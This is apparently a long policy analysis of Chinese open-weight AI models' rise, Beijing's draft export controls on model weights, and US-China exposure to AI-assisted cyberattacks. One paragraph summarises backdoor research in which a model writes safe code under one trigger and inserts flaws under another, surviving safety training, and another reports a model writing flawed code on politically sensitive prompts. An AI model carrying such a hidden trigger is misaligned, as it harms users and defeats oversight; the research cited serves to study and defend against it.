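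Chinese models had also taken the lead before the order. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which covers twelve months of OpenRouter data, dates the lead to about 19 March, after which Chinese models came first almost every day. Quartz (2026) reports CNBC's finding that American companies sent 4.5 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30 per cent in every week since 8 February 2026.

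AI Central's newsletter *The Undercut* asserts that American firms' use of Chinese models surged during the suspension, but it gives only a June peak of 46 per cent and no weekly figures. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that the share then reached 63 per cent in the first week of July and was about 58 per cent for the month. If the two series are comparable, the sharpest rise came just as Fable 5 returned. Some firms may have needed a few weeks to switch, so this timing doesn't rule out an effect, but one wouldn't expect it if they had simply been replacing a missing model.

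Chinese models have kept their lead since. In the week to 22 November they handled 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. These totals seem to cover only the most-used models, since they leave over a third of the traffic unassigned. Chinese models had by then come first for 30 weeks in a row, so the streak began about six weeks before the order.

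If the suspension had a lasting effect, it was most likely to help Z.ai gain users. One of Z.ai's later models, GLM-5.3-Flash, had nearly 6 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in November, close to GLM-5.2's share at the end of June. The suspension probably brought GLM-5.2 attention that it would otherwise have shared with Fable 5. But Z.ai has released better models since, and those would have attracted customers anyway.

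OpenRouter is a poor test of Lo's argument in one important respect, because it doesn't count companies that run a model on their own machines, as a buyer worried about losing access would do. Downloads would be better evidence, but the available figures don't isolate June. *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, put Kimi K3 first on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early August, with 968,000 downloads, but Moonshot had released that model two weeks after the suspension ended.

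### Why companies say they switched

Companies that have announced a switch to Chinese models mostly cite cost. Lindy, an American start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. The timing fits Lo's argument, but Lindy's chief executive said the reason was the millions of dollars it would save, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and a Kimi model the default for its engineers and halved its AI costs, OhmyNews reports. Airbnb moved its customer-service system from GPT to Alibaba's Qwen for speed and cost.

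The price difference alone could explain a lot of switching, even without US restrictions. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, by Gordon's figures. Companies also began to feel such differences more directly this year, as American developers moved from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped staff use of AI or pushed employees towards cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*.

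Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that companies increasingly want cheaper systems they can control and customise, which often means Chinese models, Wallstreetcn reports. The June order gave them another reason to want that control.

### Relying on neither country

In India, lawyers and executives warned against relying on any single foreign supplier, rather than simply recommending Chinese models. Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that "model access is now a supply-chain risk" and that companies should get their models from several regions. He also recommended small models and open-weight models that a company hosts itself. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said critical sectors that depend on foreign technology should always have an Indian fallback.

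They had reason to distrust both suppliers. By July Reuters was reporting that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best models, and in the autumn Beijing published draft export rules. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the draft would let Indian companies keep using weights they have already downloaded. They might not get the next version, though, and could fall behind as a result.

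European buyers who want to depend on neither country can turn to the French developer Mistral. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge named it among the likely beneficiaries of the June order, along with the Canadian developer Cohere and the better Chinese open-weight models, so he expected some of the business to go to China. JDN found, however, that Mistral's models handled barely 0.6 per cent of the year's traffic on OpenRouter and never made a monthly top five.

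Reactions in other countries were just as mixed. According to Gordon, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which would replace one American supplier with another. In South Korea, where the state was already funding a competition to build Korean models, the founder of the start-up Upstage called for as much self-reliance as possible.

### Why Chinese developers published their weights

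Publishing a model that cost millions of dollars to train has clear advantages for a developer that few foreigners have heard of. Anyone can try the model without signing a contract with a Chinese company or sending it any data, which makes the model easier to trust. Outsiders also improve it. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face over a billion times and built 113,000 variations on them.

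A shortage of chips probably adds to the attraction. When an American hosting company runs DeepSeek's model for an American customer, it uses its own chips, which leaves DeepSeek's free for training or for customers at home.

When another company hosts DeepSeek's model, that company also keeps the revenue. Developers of open-weight models can sell access through their own APIs, but they compete with every other company that runs the same weights. Alibaba is better placed because it owns a cloud business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who try an open Qwen model on their own computers later need to rent computing power to run a product, and Alibaba can sell them that. Alibaba has also considered charging for the weights themselves. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of the revenue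 that large commercial users make from an open-weight model.

Chinese models lead in traffic on OpenRouter but not in revenue. In July, OhmyNews reported, Anthropic handled 12 to 13 per cent of the platform's tokens but received more than half of all spending. Customers were paying roughly seven times as much per token, or more, for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's. DeepSeek seems to have some room to charge more. Its traffic kept growing after it raised prices significantly in August, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

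### Why Alibaba closed its flagship

On 16 November Alibaba released the finished version of Qwen4-Max without its weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active for each token, and costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon" but gave no date, sizes or licence.

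Alibaba was already withholding the weights of most of its top models before Qwen4-Max, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts that release with earlier Qwen flagships. The company first withheld a major model's weights in September 2025, with Qwen3-Max, and did the same with the flagships that followed, through at least April. In August it broke with that practice by promising to publish Qwen3.8-Max's weights, then returned to it with Qwen4-Max.

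Alibaba is most likely keeping its best model closed to make money. It aims to earn $100 billion a year from its cloud business within five years. It collects every fee for the use of a closed model, while its smaller open models continue to attract developers. Qwen is already famous, so publishing its best model would bring Alibaba less new attention than it would bring a start-up.

Security and politics may also have played a part. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after incidents that raised concern about open-weight models and hacking. Safeguards are easier to keep in place when nobody else holds the weights. Qwen4-Max is also large enough to fall under Beijing's draft controls on exporting weights, which would not restrict API access. But Alibaba was withholding the weights of its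 flagship models a year before that draft appeared, so the rules can at most have reinforced a decision it had commercial reasons to make.

The decision gives up the advantage that Z.ai advertised in June. An Indian company that builds on Qwen4-Max can lose access to it as quickly as it could lose access to Claude, if Alibaba or either government orders it.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

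Some Americans use Chinese models without knowing it. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, announced its Composer 2 model. Within a day a developer found an identifier in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to @IT's *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* (2026), a Japanese report. Cursor admitted that it should have disclosed its use of Kimi K2.5. It used the model again for Composer 2.5 in May, this time openly, and said that 85 per cent of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 had gone into its own additional training.

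Cursor's dependence on Chinese models is milder than a foreign customer's dependence on Claude. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch Composer off, because Cursor holds a copy of the weights. If China stopped publishing models, Cursor would have to build on an ageing base or find another supplier. That would hurt Cursor over a year or two, but it would not immediately stop anyone from working.

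American critics have other worries, and the evidence for them varies.

Many companies fear that a Chinese model will send their data to China. Where the data goes depends on who runs the model, as @IT explains. Ollama, which offers Kimi K3 as a service, advertises that it hosts the model in the United States and Europe and keeps no customer data. The worry makes more sense for DeepSeek's own app, or for Qwen4-Max, which only Alibaba can supply. An agent with internet access could also send data somewhere its owner didn't intend, whether it runs on a Chinese or an American model.

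**Censorship** survives the move to an American server because the developer trains it into the weights. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Further training can remove some of this, as the American search company Perplexity tried to do with DeepSeek's R1. Censorship may also affect programming. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that R1 wrote seriously flawed code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, with the rate rising from 19 to 27 per cent in one case. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accident of training than sabotage.

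*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that a developer could train a model to misbehave on a secret signal. Their model wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a backdoor in a leading Chinese model. That is only moderately reassuring, since testers who don't know the signal could easily miss one.

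American limits on Chinese models have mostly applied to government use. Texas and New York, for example, banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. In July 2026 Washington was considering wider restrictions, and Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that signed an open letter supporting open models, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology. Sanctions could stop American companies from paying Moonshot or hosting its models, but they could not remove the copies people already have, and they would take away some of the cheapest models American businesses use.

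### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Chinese companies have also been reducing their dependence on American models. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July. A developer had found that the tool contained code that detected whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI developer. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

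Anthropic's terms already barred Alibaba's staff from using Claude Code, so Alibaba's own ban suggests that its programmers still found the American tool useful enough that the company had to forbid it. Alibaba had a sound security reason, because a programming tool can read a company's source code and Claude Code was already checking who its users were. Alibaba could also do without the tool more easily than most Chinese companies, since it makes its own coding models.

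The Chinese government has discouraged such use too. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that the Ministry of State Security warned people against buying access to American models from unofficial resellers, which might encrypt data poorly, keep it, or substitute a different model. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had found resellers offering Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, so some Chinese programmers will probably take the risk.

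## Why does Beijing now want to control exports of its own models?

Beijing has been warning its citizens about American models, and since the spring of 2026 it has also been working on limits on foreign access to Chinese ones. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of China's largest models. The government still encourages developers to publish their weights.

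The draft would change less than it appears to. Foreigners could still use the restricted models over the internet, and developers could still publish weights after a filing that MOFCOM expects to clear almost immediately. The draft's main effect, and probably its main purpose, would be to keep in China the know-how behind the models, such as training code and methods for running large clusters of chips. However, the same rules would let Beijing hold back later models if it changed its mind.

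### From Manus to the October draft

Open models have served the Chinese state well. They won Chinese developers a large following abroad, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. They also support Beijing's claim to be sharing AI with poorer countries while Washington restricts it. At the 2026 World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

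Beijing has controlled some AI technology for years. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, The Straits Times reports. A buyer then needed approval from both Beijing and Washington to acquire TikTok's recommendation software.

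Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, was a harder case because the whole company had moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and the state planning agency led a security review and ordered Meta in April 2026 to unwind the purchase. The authorities also began investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export rules, according to unnamed sources in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 7 July carried by The Straits Times.

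According to that report, MOFCOM had spent the past month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had discussed making it an offence under China's national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the consultations also covered chip designs and training data, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

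Much of this came before Washington's order of 12 June against Anthropic, so it was not all a response to that order. Beijing blocked the Manus sale in April and tightened its rules on overseas deals in early June. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary.

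The October draft is much milder than that proposal. Large open-weight models would need little more than the filing the experts had suggested for basic tools. MOFCOM says it consulted the main companies before drafting, and they had strong reason to argue for milder rules.

### What the draft covers

Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the Chinese text by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

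The bans are narrow. One covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers high-performance agents used inside such systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists models trained on "core data", the most tightly protected category in Chinese law, and some tools for checking whether media are genuine. None of the bans in Akin's summary applies to a general-purpose model merely because it is very capable.

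AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it met specified benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the ministries chose to restrict exports of this technology rather than ban them because defenders use it too. The company 360 could therefore apply to sell its Tulongfeng system abroad, while a program that produced self-altering malware could not be exported.

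Another group of entries covers clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. A company would need a licence to export advanced methods for connecting the chips, scheduling traffic between them, combining different types of chip, and keeping a job running when some of them fail. Chinese developers have had to work hard on these problems because they train on less powerful and less reliable hardware. A foreign company with many different types of chip could learn a lot from their solutions.

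The draft also restricts design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, some memory-chip designs, voiceprint recognition, and translation between Chinese and the country's minority languages. The last two have little to do with competition in frontier models. ChinaTalk classes the minority-language controls as a matter of state security.

### Important data and the three tests

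Press accounts disagree about which large models would need a licence. According to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, a model would need one if it was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If Bloomberg is right, a developer would not need a licence to export a 3-trillion-parameter model trained on ordinary web pages.

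A model that meets either of two separate entries in the Chinese text would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate ground for requiring a licence, and add that the exceptions to it don't exempt a model from the other entry. Akin also lists the two entries separately, as does the *South China Morning Post* account cited by Shivam.

The entry on important data has two exceptions. The first applies if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material, has not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's answers. The developer must also take suitable security measures. If regulators measure the 0.1 per cent in tokens, 30 trillion tokens of training material could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data. The second exception covers important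 data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources.

The other entry covers the core technology of leading models: the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. It applies if the model meets any one of three tests.

- **Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP.** President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, and California uses it in its law on frontier AI. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. The largest Chinese runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, by Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites.
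- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** This catches more Chinese models, because many are very large but have few active parameters, which keeps their training compute down. A developer could avoid the test by stopping just short of 2 trillion.
- **A place in the global top ten.** The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide call volume, safety, training efficiency or something else. It must come from a mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisation or a large industrial platform, but the draft doesn't name any.

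The ranking test covers strong models that the parameter test misses, since a strong model with 1.9 trillion parameters would probably still appear in at least one top-ten ranking. But it could also cover a cheap, moderately capable model just because many people use it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which was popular on OpenRouter in November, may well have qualified.

### Which models would need a licence

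The table applies the three tests to four models. It leaves aside the question of important data, since outsiders can't check what the developers trained on.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten | Would its core technology be covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Very likely | Yes, except what Moonshot has already published |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | Yes | Likely | Yes, except what Alibaba has already published |
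| GLM-5.4 | Almost certainly not | No, 750 billion | Probably on at least one measure | Probably |
| GLM-5.5 (planned) | Probably not | Yes, about 3 trillion | Unknown until release | Yes |

The draft covers Kimi K3 in principle, but it exempts AI technology that is already public, and Moonshot published the model's weights in July. A company in Jakarta can still download them. Moonshot has not published its training code or data, so it would need a licence to sell that code to the same company.

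GLM-5.4 is the least certain case. Its base model was far below the compute threshold, and another round of post-training is very unlikely to have made up the difference, so it would probably have to qualify through the rankings. If Z.ai's claims for the model are even roughly true, some evaluator will almost certainly put it in the top ten in at least one category.

GLM-5.5 would be covered whatever its rank. If the earlier guesses about its design are right, Z.ai will use only about a quarter of the compute the first test requires, but the model's size alone is enough for it to be covered.

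Other large developers will soon be in the same position. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others to pass 2 trillion parameters. The limit covers only a few models now but may cover most Chinese flagships in 2027. MOFCOM promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, so it could raise the limit later.

### What foreigners could still use

For covered models, MOFCOM mainly asks whether restricted technology moves out of China. In answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry applied this test to the usual ways of selling a model.

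| How a covered model reaches a foreign user | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| On overseas servers that belong to the Chinese developer | Automatic licence possible |
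| On servers that belong to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

Suppose Z.ai finishes GLM-5.5 after the rules take effect and wants to publish it. Because the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, Z.ai would apply for a licence and receive it more or less immediately. It could then upload the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, after which anyone, including Amazon, could run them without Beijing's permission.

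If Z.ai instead gave the weights only to Amazon, so that Amazon could offer the model, Z.ai would need an ordinary licence and might have to wait. The draft therefore restricts a developer less for releasing its model to everyone than for giving it to a single company under contract. This makes sense if Beijing wants developers to keep releasing open models and wants to examine deals in which a foreign partner might receive more than the weights, but less sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

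Automatic licensing might also not be fully automatic. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, Shivam reports. Even a licence that takes an hour requires the developer to tell the ministry before a release, so Beijing would know in time to stop it if it wanted to.

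How rented servers are treated matters most to Moonshot, which is interested in European data centres. Kimi K3 would cause no difficulty there because its weights are public. But if Moonshot wanted to run Kimi K4 on a European company's machines before publishing the weights, it would probably need a Chinese licence to send them, and the data centre might need an American licence to supply the chips.

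It is harder to say how the controls would apply if Moonshot trains K4 in Malaysia. The weights would be created there, so they might never leave China in the ordinary sense, though the training code would. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for some joint research that uses foreign resources, but it hasn't said in its published answers whether renting a foreign company's servers counts.

### The duty to register now

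One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must register with MOFCOM first, and the duty also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete. The exporter has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It must register if it

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad, for example by licensing model weights;
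- lets the technology's owner or controller become a foreign entity; or
- falls into any other case that MOFCOM specifies later.

The third case fits Manus closely. MOFCOM would now hear about such a sale beforehand, and once the catalogue is final it could refuse a licence on export-control grounds without relying on an investment review. In ChinaTalk's view, moving the company's headquarters abroad would no longer help.

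To register an export, which is different from obtaining a licence for it, the exporter gives its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also covers exports made without a contract, which probably means open-source releases and code shared between offices of one company. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. The data would be useful if the government doesn't know how much model technology leaves the country each month.

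Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 20 November, Akin still described the new entries as proposals, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register but do not need the new licences.

### Why Beijing is doing this

MOFCOM gives security as its first reason. It says that terrorists, criminals or hostile organisations could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, and that governments must keep AI under human control. Privately, the authorities also seem to have feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit vulnerabilities in Chinese software, according to two of Reuters' sources.

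Security concerns explain the ban on self-altering malware well, as they do the controls on sensitive training data, which a model can sometimes repeat. They explain the rules for large models much less well. Keeping Kimi K4 in China would not protect a Chinese bank from an attack using Mythos. And if Beijing mainly feared that foreigners would misuse powerful Chinese models, it would be least willing to allow open-weight releases, because no one can revoke access to a model after it has been downloaded.

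The wish to keep valuable technology at home fits the draft better. A competitor would like to have almost everything in the entry on large models. API use remains unrestricted because it reveals none of the code or architecture. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same distinction in the biomedical entries, where Beijing would control ownership of a reusable drug platform but largely leave alone the drugs developed with it.

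Beijing wants to protect its developers' secrets but still lets them publish weights that cost millions of dollars to produce, perhaps because the weights are only part of what is valuable. Moonshot keeps its training data and training code private, and a competitor would need both to build the next Kimi. The draft would make it harder for that competitor to buy them, or to buy Moonshot itself. It would also let the state keep benefiting from foreign users and from the diplomatic credit for sharing.

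Official commentary supports this reading. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-owned Global Times, Chinese analysts say that China once mainly imported technology, now exports it too, and needs to stop core technology from leaving the country. The security and commercial motives also overlap in Chinese policy. In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

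Still, the draft leaves a large gap, because a foreign developer could distil a Chinese model through its API, just as Chinese developers allegedly do with Claude. Beijing has apparently decided that the income from foreign customers is worth more than closing the gap.

The third explanation is bargaining power. MOFCOM insists that the measures target no country, but Beijing has used the same catalogue for years to control technologies that other countries depend on, such as methods of processing rare earths. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), says openly, as officials do not, that the United States controls chips and other hardware and that China now has leverage of its own.

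Beijing knows how to use export controls in negotiations. In November it extended a pause in its controls on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The short extension lets Beijing keep threatening to restore the controls while the two governments talk.

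AI models give Beijing much less leverage than minerals do. A chipmaker uses up its gallium and has to buy more, whereas a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it indefinitely. Many customers could also switch to an American or French model, at a higher price or with worse results. If Beijing closed off new releases, the effect on American firms such as Cursor would be gradual, and Chinese developers would lose foreign users in the meantime. The controls on cluster technology give Beijing even less leverage over the United States, which has its own methods and better chips. Some countries that rely on cheap Chinese models would be easier to pressure.

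Bargaining therefore explains why Beijing would want this power more convincingly than why it would use it soon. The timing also supports this. Beijing published the draft a month before Washington restricted rented computing power, so the draft was not retaliation for that rule, though Beijing could now offer to soften the final version in return for licences.

MOFCOM also promises extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that China has promoted. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might get Chinese technology on better terms by joining.

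### What the controls could cost developers

Some early evidence suggests that Beijing doesn't want to stop open releases now. On 22 October, six days after the duty to register began, a social media account of China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is limited evidence, because the broadcaster had an interest in reassuring people and registering is easier than getting a licence.

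The new requirements pose a greater risk to developers that work with foreign cloud companies. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon, and Colville thinks the requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable models. Alibaba could often use automatic licences because it owns a large cloud business with data centres abroad, whereas Moonshot mostly rents computing capacity and would more often have to apply for an ordinary licence.

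The ranking test makes planning difficult even for companies that want to comply. Akin notes that the test uses a model's rank at the time of export. Suppose a Chinese start-up agrees to supply a German manufacturer with a private model and an update every three months. The first version might rank twelfth and need no licence, but the second might rank eighth and need one. The start-up could not know this when it signed the contract, and the German company might prefer a supplier without that risk.

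Founders and investors could lose money as well. Selling a start-up to a big American company is a common way for its backers to get paid, and after Manus they can no longer count on it. If Beijing also limits who may fund AI start-ups, as officials suggested in the summer, companies that already struggle to pay for computing power will have fewer places to raise money.

Lawyers are cautious about the exemptions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns clients not to treat the promised automatic licences as if they were already in force, and Akin says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register. Han Kun, another Chinese firm, had described a broader problem six months before the draft. Its *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026) explained that AI companies already faced two parallel sets of rules, the technology catalogue and the controls on dual-use goods, which overlap only in part, so clearing one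 does not guarantee clearing the other. The firm also saw regulators looking more closely at how technology actually leaves the country, and no longer only at who owns it.

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing a model before the final rules arrive, because models already public by then stay exempt. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to rush out any model above the thresholds. Z.ai can't yet do this with GLM-5.5 because American restrictions have delayed it. If the model comes out after the final rules, Z.ai will need a Chinese licence too.

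## Is China as exposed as the United States to AI-assisted cyberattack?

One fear behind Beijing's draft export rules was that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to find security flaws in Chinese software. The fear is reasonable, since selected American organisations can use Mythos and Chinese ones can't. But Chinese hackers got into American power and telephone networks well before Mythos existed, and stayed there for long periods.

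China is less able than the United States to find flaws in its own software. But the United States is probably more exposed to serious disruption, partly because of Chinese intrusions and partly because the federal government has little power to make private utilities fix their systems. Where both countries use the same software, the danger is about equal. The evidence is lopsided because the US government publishes much more about Chinese hacking than about its own.

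### What changed in April 2026

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the maker didn't intend, such as read private files. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

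Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, said that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in them and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, and 1,094 to be both real and serious. If the unchecked reports are equally good, the number of serious vulnerabilities is about

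6,202 × 1,094 ÷ 1,752 ≈ 3,900

This estimate is too high if the reviewers started with the most promising cases. Fixing the flaws was also harder than finding them. By then, Anthropic had told developers about 530 serious vulnerabilities, and the developers had repaired 75. Some maintainers of open-source projects, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

*Mythos Glasswing board brief* (2026), a sceptical brief on the security website flyingpenguin, compares the 75 repairs with all 23,019 reports. This is unfair, because Anthropic had not yet told developers about most of the flaws. The brief is more persuasive in its doubts about how new the discoveries were. Anthropic's main example was a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but programmers had fixed the same mistake in related code in 2007, and Mythos may have found the flaw because that fix was in its training data. Eight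 open-weight models could also detect the flaw. If the testers showed them the faulty section of code, as such tests often do, this was much easier than searching a whole operating system.

The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos on most hacking tests, but that those tests don't measure the ability to discover and use unknown flaws, which Anthropic claims is new. If ordinary models can find most of the same flaws, China loses little by being outside Project Glasswing. Mozilla's results suggest that it loses something, though Mozilla compared Mythos only with an older Anthropic model.

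### Why it matters who finds a flaw first

Suppose that a friendly researcher finds a flaw on day 0. The developer takes 14 days to repair it, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. A company that uses the software installs the update 30 days later, on day 44. The company is open to attack for

days exposed = day it installs the update − day an attacker learns of the flaw

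or for no time at all if the result is negative. An attacker with a weaker model might not find the flaw until day 150, when it would be useless against this company. But if the attacker has the better model and finds the flaw first, the company may stay exposed until somebody else notices it.

Attackers can discover a flaw by studying what the developer changed to repair it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks from Firefox's published fixes. If an attacker learns of the flaw this way on day 16, the company above is exposed for 28 days, and a factory that updates its machines once a year could be exposed for most of that year. A wave of repairs can therefore endanger organisations that update slowly, even though it protects those that update quickly.

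OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that AI that finds software flaws favours attackers, because they need only one way in while defenders must close them all. This is true of a single organisation, but a fix to Windows protects everyone who installs it from every attacker relying on that flaw. Attackers probably have the advantage while old flaws are found faster than people can fix them. Defenders may do better once developers routinely search new code for flaws before releasing it.

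An American head start of a few months could be long enough for well-maintained American software to be patched before Chinese models can find the same flaws. Developers customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it, and Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, according to the British estimate. Equipment that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

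### How the two countries compare

| | United States | China | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in common | Windows, Android, iOS, Linux, browsers, open-source libraries | Largely the same | Neither |
| Software of its own | Many of the makers belong to Glasswing | Many homegrown products, apparently all outside Glasswing | China |
| Speed of patching | Fast at big technology companies, slow at many utilities | Little public data | Unclear |
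| Old and unlicensed systems | Many old industrial systems | More unlicensed software, at least in the past | Probably China in offices, unclear in industry |
| Critical services online | Most, including systems once kept offline | Most, with everyday payments concentrated in two apps | Neither |
| Central power to order repairs | Weak outside the federal government | Strong on paper | United States |
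| Best defensive models | Mythos 5, for chosen organisations | Chinese models and 360's tools | China |
| Rival's skill and footholds | Well-documented Chinese footholds | Alleged US intrusions, mostly unconfirmed | United States, on public evidence |

These factors differ in importance, and they interact. A government's power to order repairs is of little use if nobody has found the flaws, and an excellent model does little for a water company with no staff to install updates.

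### Who benefits from Glasswing's repairs

Anyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including people in China. A bank in Shanghai can install the same Firefox or Windows update as a bank in New York. Anthropic has published only worldwide totals, so outsiders can't tell how much each country benefits.

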